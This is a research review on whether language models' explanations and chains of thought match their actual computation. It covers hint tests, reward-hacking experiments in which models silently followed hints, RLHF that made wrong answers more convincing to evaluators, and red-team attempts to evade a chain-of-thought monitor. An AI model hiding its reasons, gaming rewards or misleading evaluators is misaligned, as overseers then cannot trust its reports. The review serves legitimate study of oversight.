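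For question answering, the researchers based the training signal on either human judgements of similar arguments or general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, a check similar to the one evaluators had used in a pilot study.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
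|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the models became barely more accurate. In the worst case, evaluators chose wrongly between two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as much time on the outputs produced after RLHF, so they were not putting in less effort.

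Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs also passed the evaluators' tests more often and were harder to read. When the researchers instead trained models on whether their answers were correct, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the approval signal caused the problem.

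Wen and colleagues measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, not whether they could tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Their evaluators also worked quickly, and the models were small by today's standards. But checking an argument against a passage is easier than checking an explanation against a computation nobody can see. If approval training makes people fail the easier check more often, there is little reason to expect their judgement to be reliable on the harder one.

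### Why convincing reasons come cheaply

In the simplest case, developers add a separate text generator to a model and train it on explanations written by people. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such a generator will produce plausible text with no guarantee of faithfulness. It learns what people say to justify similar decisions, which it can do without any information about how the model decided.

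Agarwal and colleagues make a similar argument about language models in general. Models learn from trillions of pieces of human-written text, so their explanations resemble human ones by default. RLHF then rewards responses that seem coherent to an evaluator, which Agarwal and colleagues consider equivalent to training for plausibility. The evaluator never sees the model's computation. Suppose the code reviewer from the earlier example gave two explanations, one saying it approves patches that pass the tests and the other saying it approves patches from trusted accounts. An evaluator who knew nothing else about the model might well prefer the false explanation, and training would then make the model more likely to give it. Developers could add a checker that compares explanations with the model's behaviour, though training against a checker creates other problems.

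The automated judges that stand in for people in this training don't always match people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such judges and found that they chose structured responses 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. For vague or jargon-heavy responses, their choices differed from people's in more than half of cases. The study traced some of these biases to imbalances in the human choices used as training data. An explanation can be structured, long and technical without describing anything the model did.

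Agarwal and colleagues suggest that making explanations more plausible may make them less faithful, but they offer no experiment to support this. Chen and colleagues found almost no relation between plausibility and predictive usefulness, not a negative one, and Wen and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. The evidence supports the weaker claim that approval training does not specifically reward faithful explanations. To show a trade-off, researchers would need to measure the faithfulness of the same model's explanations before and after the training.

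### Persuasion by AI systems

Newer models are also much better at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom discussed a policy issue by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

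The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

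The study tested systems instructed to persuade people about public policy, so it doesn't show that models' explanations of themselves mislead people. The link between claims and persuasion is also partly a correlation, because limiting an AI system's messages changes their length and speed as well as their content. The effects faded too, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The finding about readers does apply to explanations. If people can't pick out false claims about policy, which they could in principle look up, they may trust a long, detailed explanation of a model whether or not its details are true. Overseers would then need a way to check explanations that doesn't depend on finding them convincing.

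### The case for plausibility

An accurate explanation is no use to an overseer who cannot follow it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible and intelligible to be useful. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users never asked to understand how an algorithm works, and suggests that they may benefit more from explanations that fit their context. It also acknowledges that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful or true.

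Faithfulness hardly matters for some purposes. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a model what 5! is. The model may have memorised the answer, but saying so would teach the student nothing, while writing out 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would show how to work it out. However, this explains the mathematics rather than the model, and the student is not trying to oversee the model.

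Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, argue against plausibility as a goal but keep a role for it. They describe a study in which neurosurgeons used heat maps, which mark the regions of a brain scan that supposedly mattered to a model's grading of a tumour. The neurosurgeons preferred maps that missed some important regions to maps that marked unexpected regions, which they found confusing. A heat map marks a region but doesn't show why it would suggest a severe tumour. Doctors can work that out from their medical knowledge only when the region is a familiar one.

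Jin and colleagues conclude that designers should change the form of explanations but let their content differ from what a doctor would say. For example, an explanation could describe the features of a marked region as well as its location. This would let an overseer understand an unexpected reason, which may be the one she most needs to know about.

Jin and colleagues also propose using plausibility as an intermediate measure. People tend to assume that good reasons accompany good decisions, but a model's mistakes may come with equally convincing explanations. They would therefore reward explanations that look sensible when the model is right and odd when it is wrong, so that doctors doubt the model in the right cases. Researchers could estimate this automatically, by comparing explanations with ones people had prepared, before running expensive user studies.

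On its own, this measure would give a high score to Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined heat maps, which indicate the model's errors but show nothing about how it reached its answers. Jin and colleagues guard against this by requiring separate evidence of faithfulness before anyone claims that an explanation makes a model transparent.

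## Do language models' stated reasons match what they compute?

Language models' stated reasons often don't fully match what they compute. The models regularly leave out something that decided their answer, and they sometimes describe a procedure they did not carry out. Most of the evidence comes from tests that plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions using it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right answer to every example question had the same letter, and the models tended to pick that letter for the next question. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led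 to a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

### Hints in reasoning models

By 2025, developers were selling reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether these longer chains revealed more about how the models reached their answers. The study used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

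The questions were multiple-choice. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours an answer, or invented metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information. The hinted answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

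In one example, Claude answered D to the plain question and C once the metadata pointed to C. The score is the share of such switches that the model disclosed:

faithfulness = switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint / all switched answers

Answers that the hint did not change are not evidence either way. A model may occasionally switch answers by chance, but on a four-option question, a random switch to one of the other three options would land on the hinted one only about a third of the time.

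| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them | DeepSeek R1 mentioned them |
|---|---|---|
| All types, on average | 25% | 39% |
| The class that includes "unauthorized access" | 41% | 19% |

An overseer would especially want to know about the second class of hints. Claude mentioned these more often than hints in general and R1 mentioned them less often, so the results don't show whether troubling influences are generally more likely to go unreported. Both models left them out of most of their chains of thought.

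The unfaithful chains were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models also omitted hints more often on harder questions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models even wrote that they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using one.

The rates also depend heavily on the hint. Barez and colleagues report another study in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not write long reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the study used only one set of questions and only sycophancy hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. R1's score ranges from 19% to 59% across these tests, so no single figure describes how faithful the model is. The gap between R1 and V3 suggests that training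 a model to reason at length makes it more likely to mention what influenced it.

Anthropic tested whether training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems would make its chain of thought more faithful. The researchers expected that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also disclose more in it. Faithfulness at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, and much more training of the same kind did not raise it further.

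In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. This imitates reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers measure success. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in more than half of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the model must choose which of four things increases cancer risk. A hint points to fish, a wrong answer, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

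This second experiment is closer to what worries overseers, because the model does something its developers would not want. But the researchers had rewarded that behaviour, in quizzes where the model could follow the hint without written reasoning. Anthropic lists the artificial setting, the ease of the tasks, and the small range of hints and developers among its study's limitations. If a model can't do a task without writing down its reasoning, it might have to reveal its real reasons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined this possibility with more complicated hints.

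### Contradictory answers without hints

Ordinary users don't plant hints, so models might be more faithful in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning by asking plainly worded questions in both directions.

Researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. They then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The same reasoning gives yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, this time arguing that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but together they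 suggest that something other than geography was pushing the model towards "no".

The researchers repeated this with 4,834 pairs of questions about places, books, films and people, sampling ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. The model leaned towards yes or towards no across the whole group of similar questions, by at least 5 points.
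3. The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

| Developer | Share of question pairs with unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini 13.49%, ChatGPT-4o 0.49%, GPT-4o (August 2024) 0.37% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 7.42%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.84%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 0.45%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with long reasoning 0.04% to 0.25% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.54%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.17%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14% |
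| Qwen | Qwen 32B 4.50% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 3.25%, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 2.09% |
| DeepSeek | V3 1.23%, R1 0.37% |

The Llama 3.1 70B model in this table has not been trained to follow instructions or please users. Its rate is higher than its trained counterpart's, so training for approval can't be the only cause.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint in 75% of the cases that Anthropic counted, but with long reasoning it was unfaithful on at most 0.25% of the question pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Anthropic counted only answers that a hidden influence had already changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their pairs, and in most of them the model's lean was too weak to change the answer. The second kind of figure is more useful for judging how often reasoning misleads in ordinary use, though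 it covers only simple factual comparisons, and the first is more useful for judging whether the model would disclose a hidden influence if there were one.

The lowest rates in the table may not mean much, because one of the researchers checked a sample of the final questions by hand and found that about 2% were still ambiguous. Several models had rates lower than that. In a separate check, the researchers compared only places at nearly the same longitude or latitude, so that "south of" or "east of" was clearer. In that check, GPT-4o (August 2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no unfaithful pairs, but the rate was still 9.06% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.72% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

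Another explanation is that rewording a question makes a model recall different facts and reason faithfully from them to a different answer. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, for the typical model, the only visible fault was that the facts changed, for example when a film had a different release date in each answer. Two findings show that this explanation is incomplete. In a further 18% of pairs, the model cited the same facts both times but changed its argument, as Gemini did with the salt flat. And in Llama 3.3 70B, activations from before the model had written any reasoning predicted about two thirds of the variation in how often it answered yes to different types of question. The model's lean towards yes or no was therefore partly in place before its stated reasons, although the researchers say they have not established the direction of causation.

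The researchers also examined harder mathematics, using problems from the Putnam competition for university students. They kept only correct answers and looked for plainly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without long reasoning, had to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It found a solution for n = 1, tried one combination for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination of the constraints ruled out every n ≥ 2. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but its written reasoning contains no such examination. When the researchers showed Claude the step in a separate conversation, it judged the deduction invalid. For all three developers tested, reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than the same developer's ordinary models.

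Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is better for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for confirming that it is sound. Flawed reasoning is good grounds for doubt, but even when the reasoning holds up, the model might have argued just as well for the opposite answer.

### An explanation checked against the model's internals

Hint tests and reversed questions show that a model's stated reasons leave something out, but not what the model did instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which trace how much different parts of a model's computation contribute to an output. One example is the sum 36 + 59.

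*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) summarises what they found about addition. The model works along two paths at the same time. One adds single digits exactly, and the other estimates the rough size of the total. For 36 + 59 this goes as follows:

1. The exact path combines 6 and 9. Their sum is 15, so the answer must end in 5.
2. The rough path combines something near 36 with something near 60, which puts the answer somewhere in the nineties.
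3. The two results together leave only 95.

The rough path can be off by anything less than five and still identify the right answer, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart.

Barez and colleagues report that when researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the digit-by-digit method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. The model's explanation left out the other path.

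This explanation is highly plausible. Almost every reader was taught the method, and the model's training text must contain many descriptions of it. Someone who believes the explanation will also correctly predict the model's answer of 95 for this sum, and its answer to every other sum it gets right, because both methods give the true total.

The model's explanation barely helps an observer predict its answer. Anyone who expects the model to add correctly would predict 95 without the explanation, so there is no error to remove, and the normalized simulatability gain is zero or undefined. The two accounts of how the model adds would differ mainly in the mistakes they lead an observer to expect. A person who uses the school method tends to slip when a sum involves carrying. A model that combines a last digit with an estimate would be most likely to slip when the estimate is poor, whether or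 not the sum involves carrying.

The explanation is unfaithful because the model did not carry a 1 from one column to the next. It is partly right, since the model did add 6 and 9, as the school method does. But it is wrong about how the model got the 9 in 95.

The model gave this account after it had answered, so it is a self-explanation and not a chain of thought, although Barez and colleagues discuss it among failures of chains of thought. If the model had written out the carrying before it answered, it could have used the written digits in the rest of its computation, and the account could have been largely true. The case shows that a model can lack access to its own method, or fail to report it, and describe the usual human method instead. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to mislead anyone.

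Barez and colleagues describe a similar check, in which a model was given a trigonometry problem along with the remark that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 but included invented arithmetic. An analysis of the model's internals showed that the hint had produced the answer and that the written steps had little effect on it.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Critics of this research object that an explanation can leave something out without being false. The blogger nostalgebraist argued this in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (September 2024). People leave out many of the factors behind their decisions, because they aren't aware of them all or because a full list would be too long, and we don't usually consider them dishonest for it. The blogger questions why we should expect more of a language model.

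The essay also criticises experiments that alter a model's chain of thought to see whether its answer changes to match. Suppose a machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then makes you say "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is" and lets you choose the last word. If you say "French", the experimenter concludes that your stated reasoning was not your real reasoning. But the reasoning was never yours, and you already knew the answer. The essay suggests that larger models came out as less faithful in such experiments because more of the questions were easy for them.

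This is a strong objection to tampering experiments. It is weaker against experiments with planted hints, because there the model writes its own chain of thought. The hint is also more than a small influence, since the model gives a different answer without it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incompleteness as unfaithfulness. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, so a chain of thought, which is a single sequence of text, has to leave some of it out. To test their argument, they ran hint tests on three small, openly available models. At least 80% of the chains of thought behind switched answers did not mention the hint. They then ran two other tests on those chains.

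The first test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the chain had mattered. Depending on the model and the hint, the answer often changed for more than 20% of the chains, and in one case for 60%. The second test trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then checked whether the answer it gave without a chain of thought changed. For one model, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step that mattered, for every hint and set of questions.

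They also measured what happens when a model gets several attempts. Suppose that n of a model's sampled answers to a question switch to the hinted option, and c of those mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k attempts mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a hint from a Stanford professor, this reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts for Google's Gemma 3 4B, and stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With hints hidden in metadata, or in black squares that marked the answer, more attempts made little difference to any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

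The measure can't support that conclusion alone, because faithful@k rises with k by construction if even one sampled chain mentions the hint. If 10 of 100 switched answers mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.84, although the model mentions the hint at the same rate in both cases. Zaman and Srivastava reply that models that disclose hints at random would show similar growth for every kind of hint, but a model that almost never mentions metadata would also produce a flat curve for it. They also attribute the omissions to limits on length, but their experiment gave the models more attempts rather than more space, and Anthropic's unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones. Faithful@k may be more useful as a guide for overseers, who could sample several chains for an important decision and look for anything that only one of them mentions.

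Another concern is the accuracy of the automatic judge that decided whether each chain mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the chains that did. Zaman and Srivastava got the same results when they repeated their first two tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, but the faithful@k figures still depend on the judge.

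Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let x be the question, c the chain of thought the model writes for it, and c_h the chain it writes when the question includes a hint. Let p be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. The effect that travels through the chain of thought is the average of

p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The researchers take the chain of thought a model wrote when given the hint, attach it to the question without the hint, and see whether the hinted answer becomes more likely. With the professor hint it did, for all three small models and all three sets of questions, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. The text therefore contributed to the answer and was not just a justification added after the decision.

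But a chain of thought can affect a model's answer and still mislead its reader. Anthropic's imagined argument that fish causes cancer would probably make a model more likely to answer "fish" if someone attached it to the plain question, so it would probably pass this test. It would also pass the three-dots test if the model changed its answer without it. A doctor who read the argument would still not know that the model had argued for fish because of a hint. These tests can show that the stated reasons affected the answer, but not why the model gave those reasons, which is what the hint test examines.

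Barez and colleagues take the opposing side, but they differ less from the critics than their title suggests. They require an explanation to disclose all the relevant causes of a conclusion, but not to match the internal computation one for one. They also distinguish a causal chain of thought, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one, which also reports the computation accurately. Most of Zaman and Srivastava's findings are evidence that the chains are causal. The dispute is then about whether a hint that reversed the answer is a relevant cause, and it is hard to see why it would not be.

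However, their own definition also requires the reasoning to be correct, so an accurate report of a model's bad reasoning would count as unfaithful. This is a flaw because an overseer most needs a faithful explanation when the reasoning is bad. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition avoids this problem.

Barez and colleagues have better support for their claims about how people use chains of thought. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They recommend that people keep using chains of thought to communicate, but not rely on them as evidence of how a model decided unless a separate test supports them. Nostalgebraist also warns against trusting chains of thought blindly, and would probably accept much of this. But he objects that researchers tolerate similar flaws in other ways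 of studying models, which are harder to read and describe less.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers a practical way to distinguish unfaithful chains of thought from incomplete ones. It ran counterfactual experiments on a reasoning model without planting hints. In some cases the chain of thought gave a wrong cause for the model's decision, which makes it unfaithful in the plain sense. In others it contained no false claims but left out an important part of the decision, and a reader could not have predicted what the model did. Whether such an omission matters depends on whether the missing part would have changed what the reader expected or did.

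### Measuring newer models

The detailed rates above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the vanishing signal problem may make the same methods less informative about later models. This problem affects the reversed-question test as well as hint tests, because a pair of questions counts as unfaithful only if the model gets one of them badly wrong. A model that knew every fact and compared them correctly would have an unfaithfulness rate of 0%, even if its written reasoning had little to do with its answers.

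## Can unfaithful reasoning still reveal or predict behaviour?

An overseer who only wants to know whether a model is cheating, or what it will do with the next case, can sometimes learn this from reasoning that misstates how the model reached its answer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such reasoning often helps with both. But AI observers seem to gain more from it than people do, and newer models' reasoning contains less incriminating information.

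### Clues that take work to use

A model that reads "the answer is C" can use the hint without working anything out, so it has little need to write the hint down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested hints that take more work to use. It treats a chain of thought as a scratchpad and predicts that a model that needs the scratchpad will leave signs of its reasoning there.

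The researchers collected 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so that a correct guess was very unlikely. For each model, they kept only the problems it got wrong in all ten attempts, then added a clue to the answer. If the model answered correctly with the clue present, it had almost certainly used it.

Multiple-choice hint tests don't have this safeguard. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without any hints, the model missed 52 the first time and got 16 of those right the second time. A test that counted every such switch as undisclosed use of a hint would overstate unfaithfulness. Anthropic's hint study corrected for random guessing, but METR points out that a model may rule out one or two options and then guess among the rest.

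The researchers wrote 131 clues of graded difficulty. One was an invented record of a code change, which gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. To measure difficulty, the researchers asked each model to work out a clue's answer without any written reasoning. If the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, they called the clue trivial. If it succeeded at most 1% of the time, they concluded that the clue required written reasoning. The clues they had copied from Anthropic were trivial for all three models in the study, which were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

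METR judged the chains of thought by two definitions. Under strict faithfulness, the model must acknowledge that it used the clue. Under relaxed faithfulness, it must either acknowledge the clue or show every major step of working it out. METR illustrates the difference with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2":

| What the chain of thought contains | Strictly faithful? | Faithful in the relaxed sense? |
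|---|---|---|
| The model claims a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23 | No | Yes |
| The model writes that an image seems to indicate 23 | Yes | Yes |
| The model claims that divine inspiration gave it 23 | No | No |

Even with difficult clues, the models were not reliably faithful in the strict sense, but they were almost always faithful in the relaxed sense once a clue took some work. Among 21,272 attempts with clues that required written reasoning, the researchers found only three that plausibly failed, and they may have mislabelled even those. In one, a model working on a puzzle about sets of whole numbers tried a few small sets and then answered 113, as the clue suggested, but its reasoning contained neither the clue nor the sum.

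The dream example shows that the relaxed definition allows a false account of where a number came from. METR's main result is therefore that models write down the steps they need, which does not mean they faithfully explain why they gave an answer.

### Detecting what the text leaves out

METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could detect the use of a clue. o3 received the mathematics problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue or the rest of the prompt, and judged whether the model being tested had really solved the problem. It caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Even with trivial clues, which the chains of thought often failed to acknowledge, it caught 99% on average.

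It makes sense that a detector can succeed even when a model's written reasoning is unfaithful. If a model reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without doing the mathematics, a reader who knows what an honest solution looks like can see that the missing steps are suspicious, whatever the model wrote in their place.

METR hired expert prompters from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, to spend 119 hours trying to defeat the test. One prompt told the model to talk like a caveman and claim that its answers came from trees and stars. The model wrote that it had counted stars and stopped at 92, but it also wrote out the division that produced 92. The prompters made models less faithful on easy clues, but not on hard ones. They also failed to get past the detector, because the disguised reasoning looked too strange.

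These results are weaker evidence than the numbers suggest, for several reasons that METR acknowledges:

- The 21,272 attempts came from only about a hundred clues, of which about 55 required written reasoning for a typical model. Many of them were close variants of one another.
- Models ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers used an unnatural prompt that pressed them to use the clues. This probably made the chains of thought odder and easier to detect.
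- The attempts with and without clues used different problems and prompts, so the detector may have picked up some of those differences.
- The prompters could only give instructions. Training might teach a model to hide its reasoning more effectively.

When cheating is rare, most of the outputs the detector flags could be honest. Suppose a developer checks 100,000 outputs, of which 100 involve cheating. At METR's rates, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 honest outputs. METR considers its error rates acceptable for low-stakes monitoring, such as looking for deliberately insecure code, but not for ensuring that a model never breaks into an important system.

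### Why long reasoning has to appear in the text

METR's study relies on a claim about how language models are built, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which passes each piece of text through a fixed series of layers in one direction. Early layers can use a result computed in a late layer only if the model writes it down as text, which they then read when the model produces the next piece. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the chain of thought.

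Korbak and colleagues distinguish between the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. Models often write down reasoning they could have done silently, and some have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. This propensity is useful to overseers, but a change in training might remove it. Necessity should last longer, because a model that needs to write out its reasoning to do a task could no longer do it if it stopped.

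The argument shows that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but not that the incriminating part will. A model asked to write a complicated program might need to work out the program's structure in writing, but silently decide to leave a security flaw in it. A model could also use words in ways that no reader understands. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn from human text and tend to use written reasoning much as people do.

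Some harmful behaviour needs hardly any reasoning. METR's examples include taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé, agreeing with a user to please them, and acting slightly differently during a test. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model would be another example if it were a language model, because using a defendant's race takes no planning. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour isn't strong evidence that a model is safe.

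METR suggests making such behaviour harder. A model may be able to lie in a single step, but if overseers question two copies of it separately, both have to tell the same lie, which takes coordination and probably written planning.

### How much self-explanations help prediction

METR's detector looked for one known kind of behaviour, but an overseer often wants to know what a model will do with the next patient or loan applicant. Mayne and colleagues applied their measure of predictive gain to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs, income and moral dilemmas.

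On average, every model's explanations helped the AI observers predict its behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This removed 11.0% to 36.5% of their prediction errors, a measure called normalized simulatability gain. The result held when the observers read chains of thought instead of self-explanations. Larger models explained themselves better within the Qwen and Gemma families, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

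The gain varied a lot by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations didn't help at all. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model whose explanations are useful in medicine will also explain its ethical choices well.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five AI observers predicted wrongly after reading it. One example is GPT-5.2's claim that it would not take active measures in the car dilemma. The rate of highly misleading explanations was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 12.9% for the smallest Gemma model. For the larger models they list, it was between 5.8% and 8.8%, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these cases may reflect inconsistent answers instead of a bad explanation.

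Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to put into words how they use relevant facts. The misleading explanations did not seem to be mainly attempts to hide bias. In the income task, observers were misled more often when a person's education or occupation changed between the two cases, but not when race, sex or age did. In the breast cancer task, they were most likely to be misled when radiation therapy changed, although the model's answers depended most on the tumour's degree of malignancy. However, none of these tasks gave a model an obvious reason to misreport, and the researchers leave open whether the results would apply to a model that had one.

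### Do models know something special about themselves?

Explanations could help an observer simply because they contain sensible remarks about the case. That would explain why most of the benefit remained when Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from other model families. The table shows the gap for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | Prediction errors removed by the model's own explanations | Prediction errors removed by other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
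|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, the models' own explanations did better than those from other models, even stronger ones. The Gemma models had this advantage even though they don't write long reasoning before they answer, which suggests that it doesn't come only from models rereading their chain of thought. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model has some access to its own decision-making that outsiders lack.

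The advantage is small, and it may have a simpler cause than introspection. A model that generally gives age a lot of weight may both judge patients by age and mention age when asked for reasons. Its explanation would then help predict its other answers even if the model had no access to how it reached this one.

### People gain less than AI observers

Mayne and colleagues used only AI observers, whereas *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested people and found a much smaller benefit. Its 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer yes/no questions that were variations on a question it had already answered. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of about 5%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, so the increase could be due to chance.

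The volunteers' confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An overseer given these explanations would feel much surer of her predictions, though they would be hardly any more accurate. One volunteer read GPT-4's remark comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that it would also judge police work to be dangerous. The researchers use this as an example of a persuasive explanation that doesn't determine the model's next answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a general rule that applied directly to the new question.

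AI observers improved much more on the same kind of task. A weaker observer gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, partly because the stronger one predicted better without explanations. But AI observers matched the volunteers' predictions on yes/no questions only about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. An explanation's score with AI observers is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a person.

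### Fluent explanations and useful ones

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation using a single AI observer. Three small open models answered questions about short passages, and the observer predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some explanations were feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the answer. The researchers found these parts by changing the passage and measuring the effect on the model's output, then turned the results into sentences.

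| Explanation | Rise in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixed template naming the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Fixed template naming the most influential word or part of a word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Influential text rewritten by a language model into a fluent sentence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's own reasons, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

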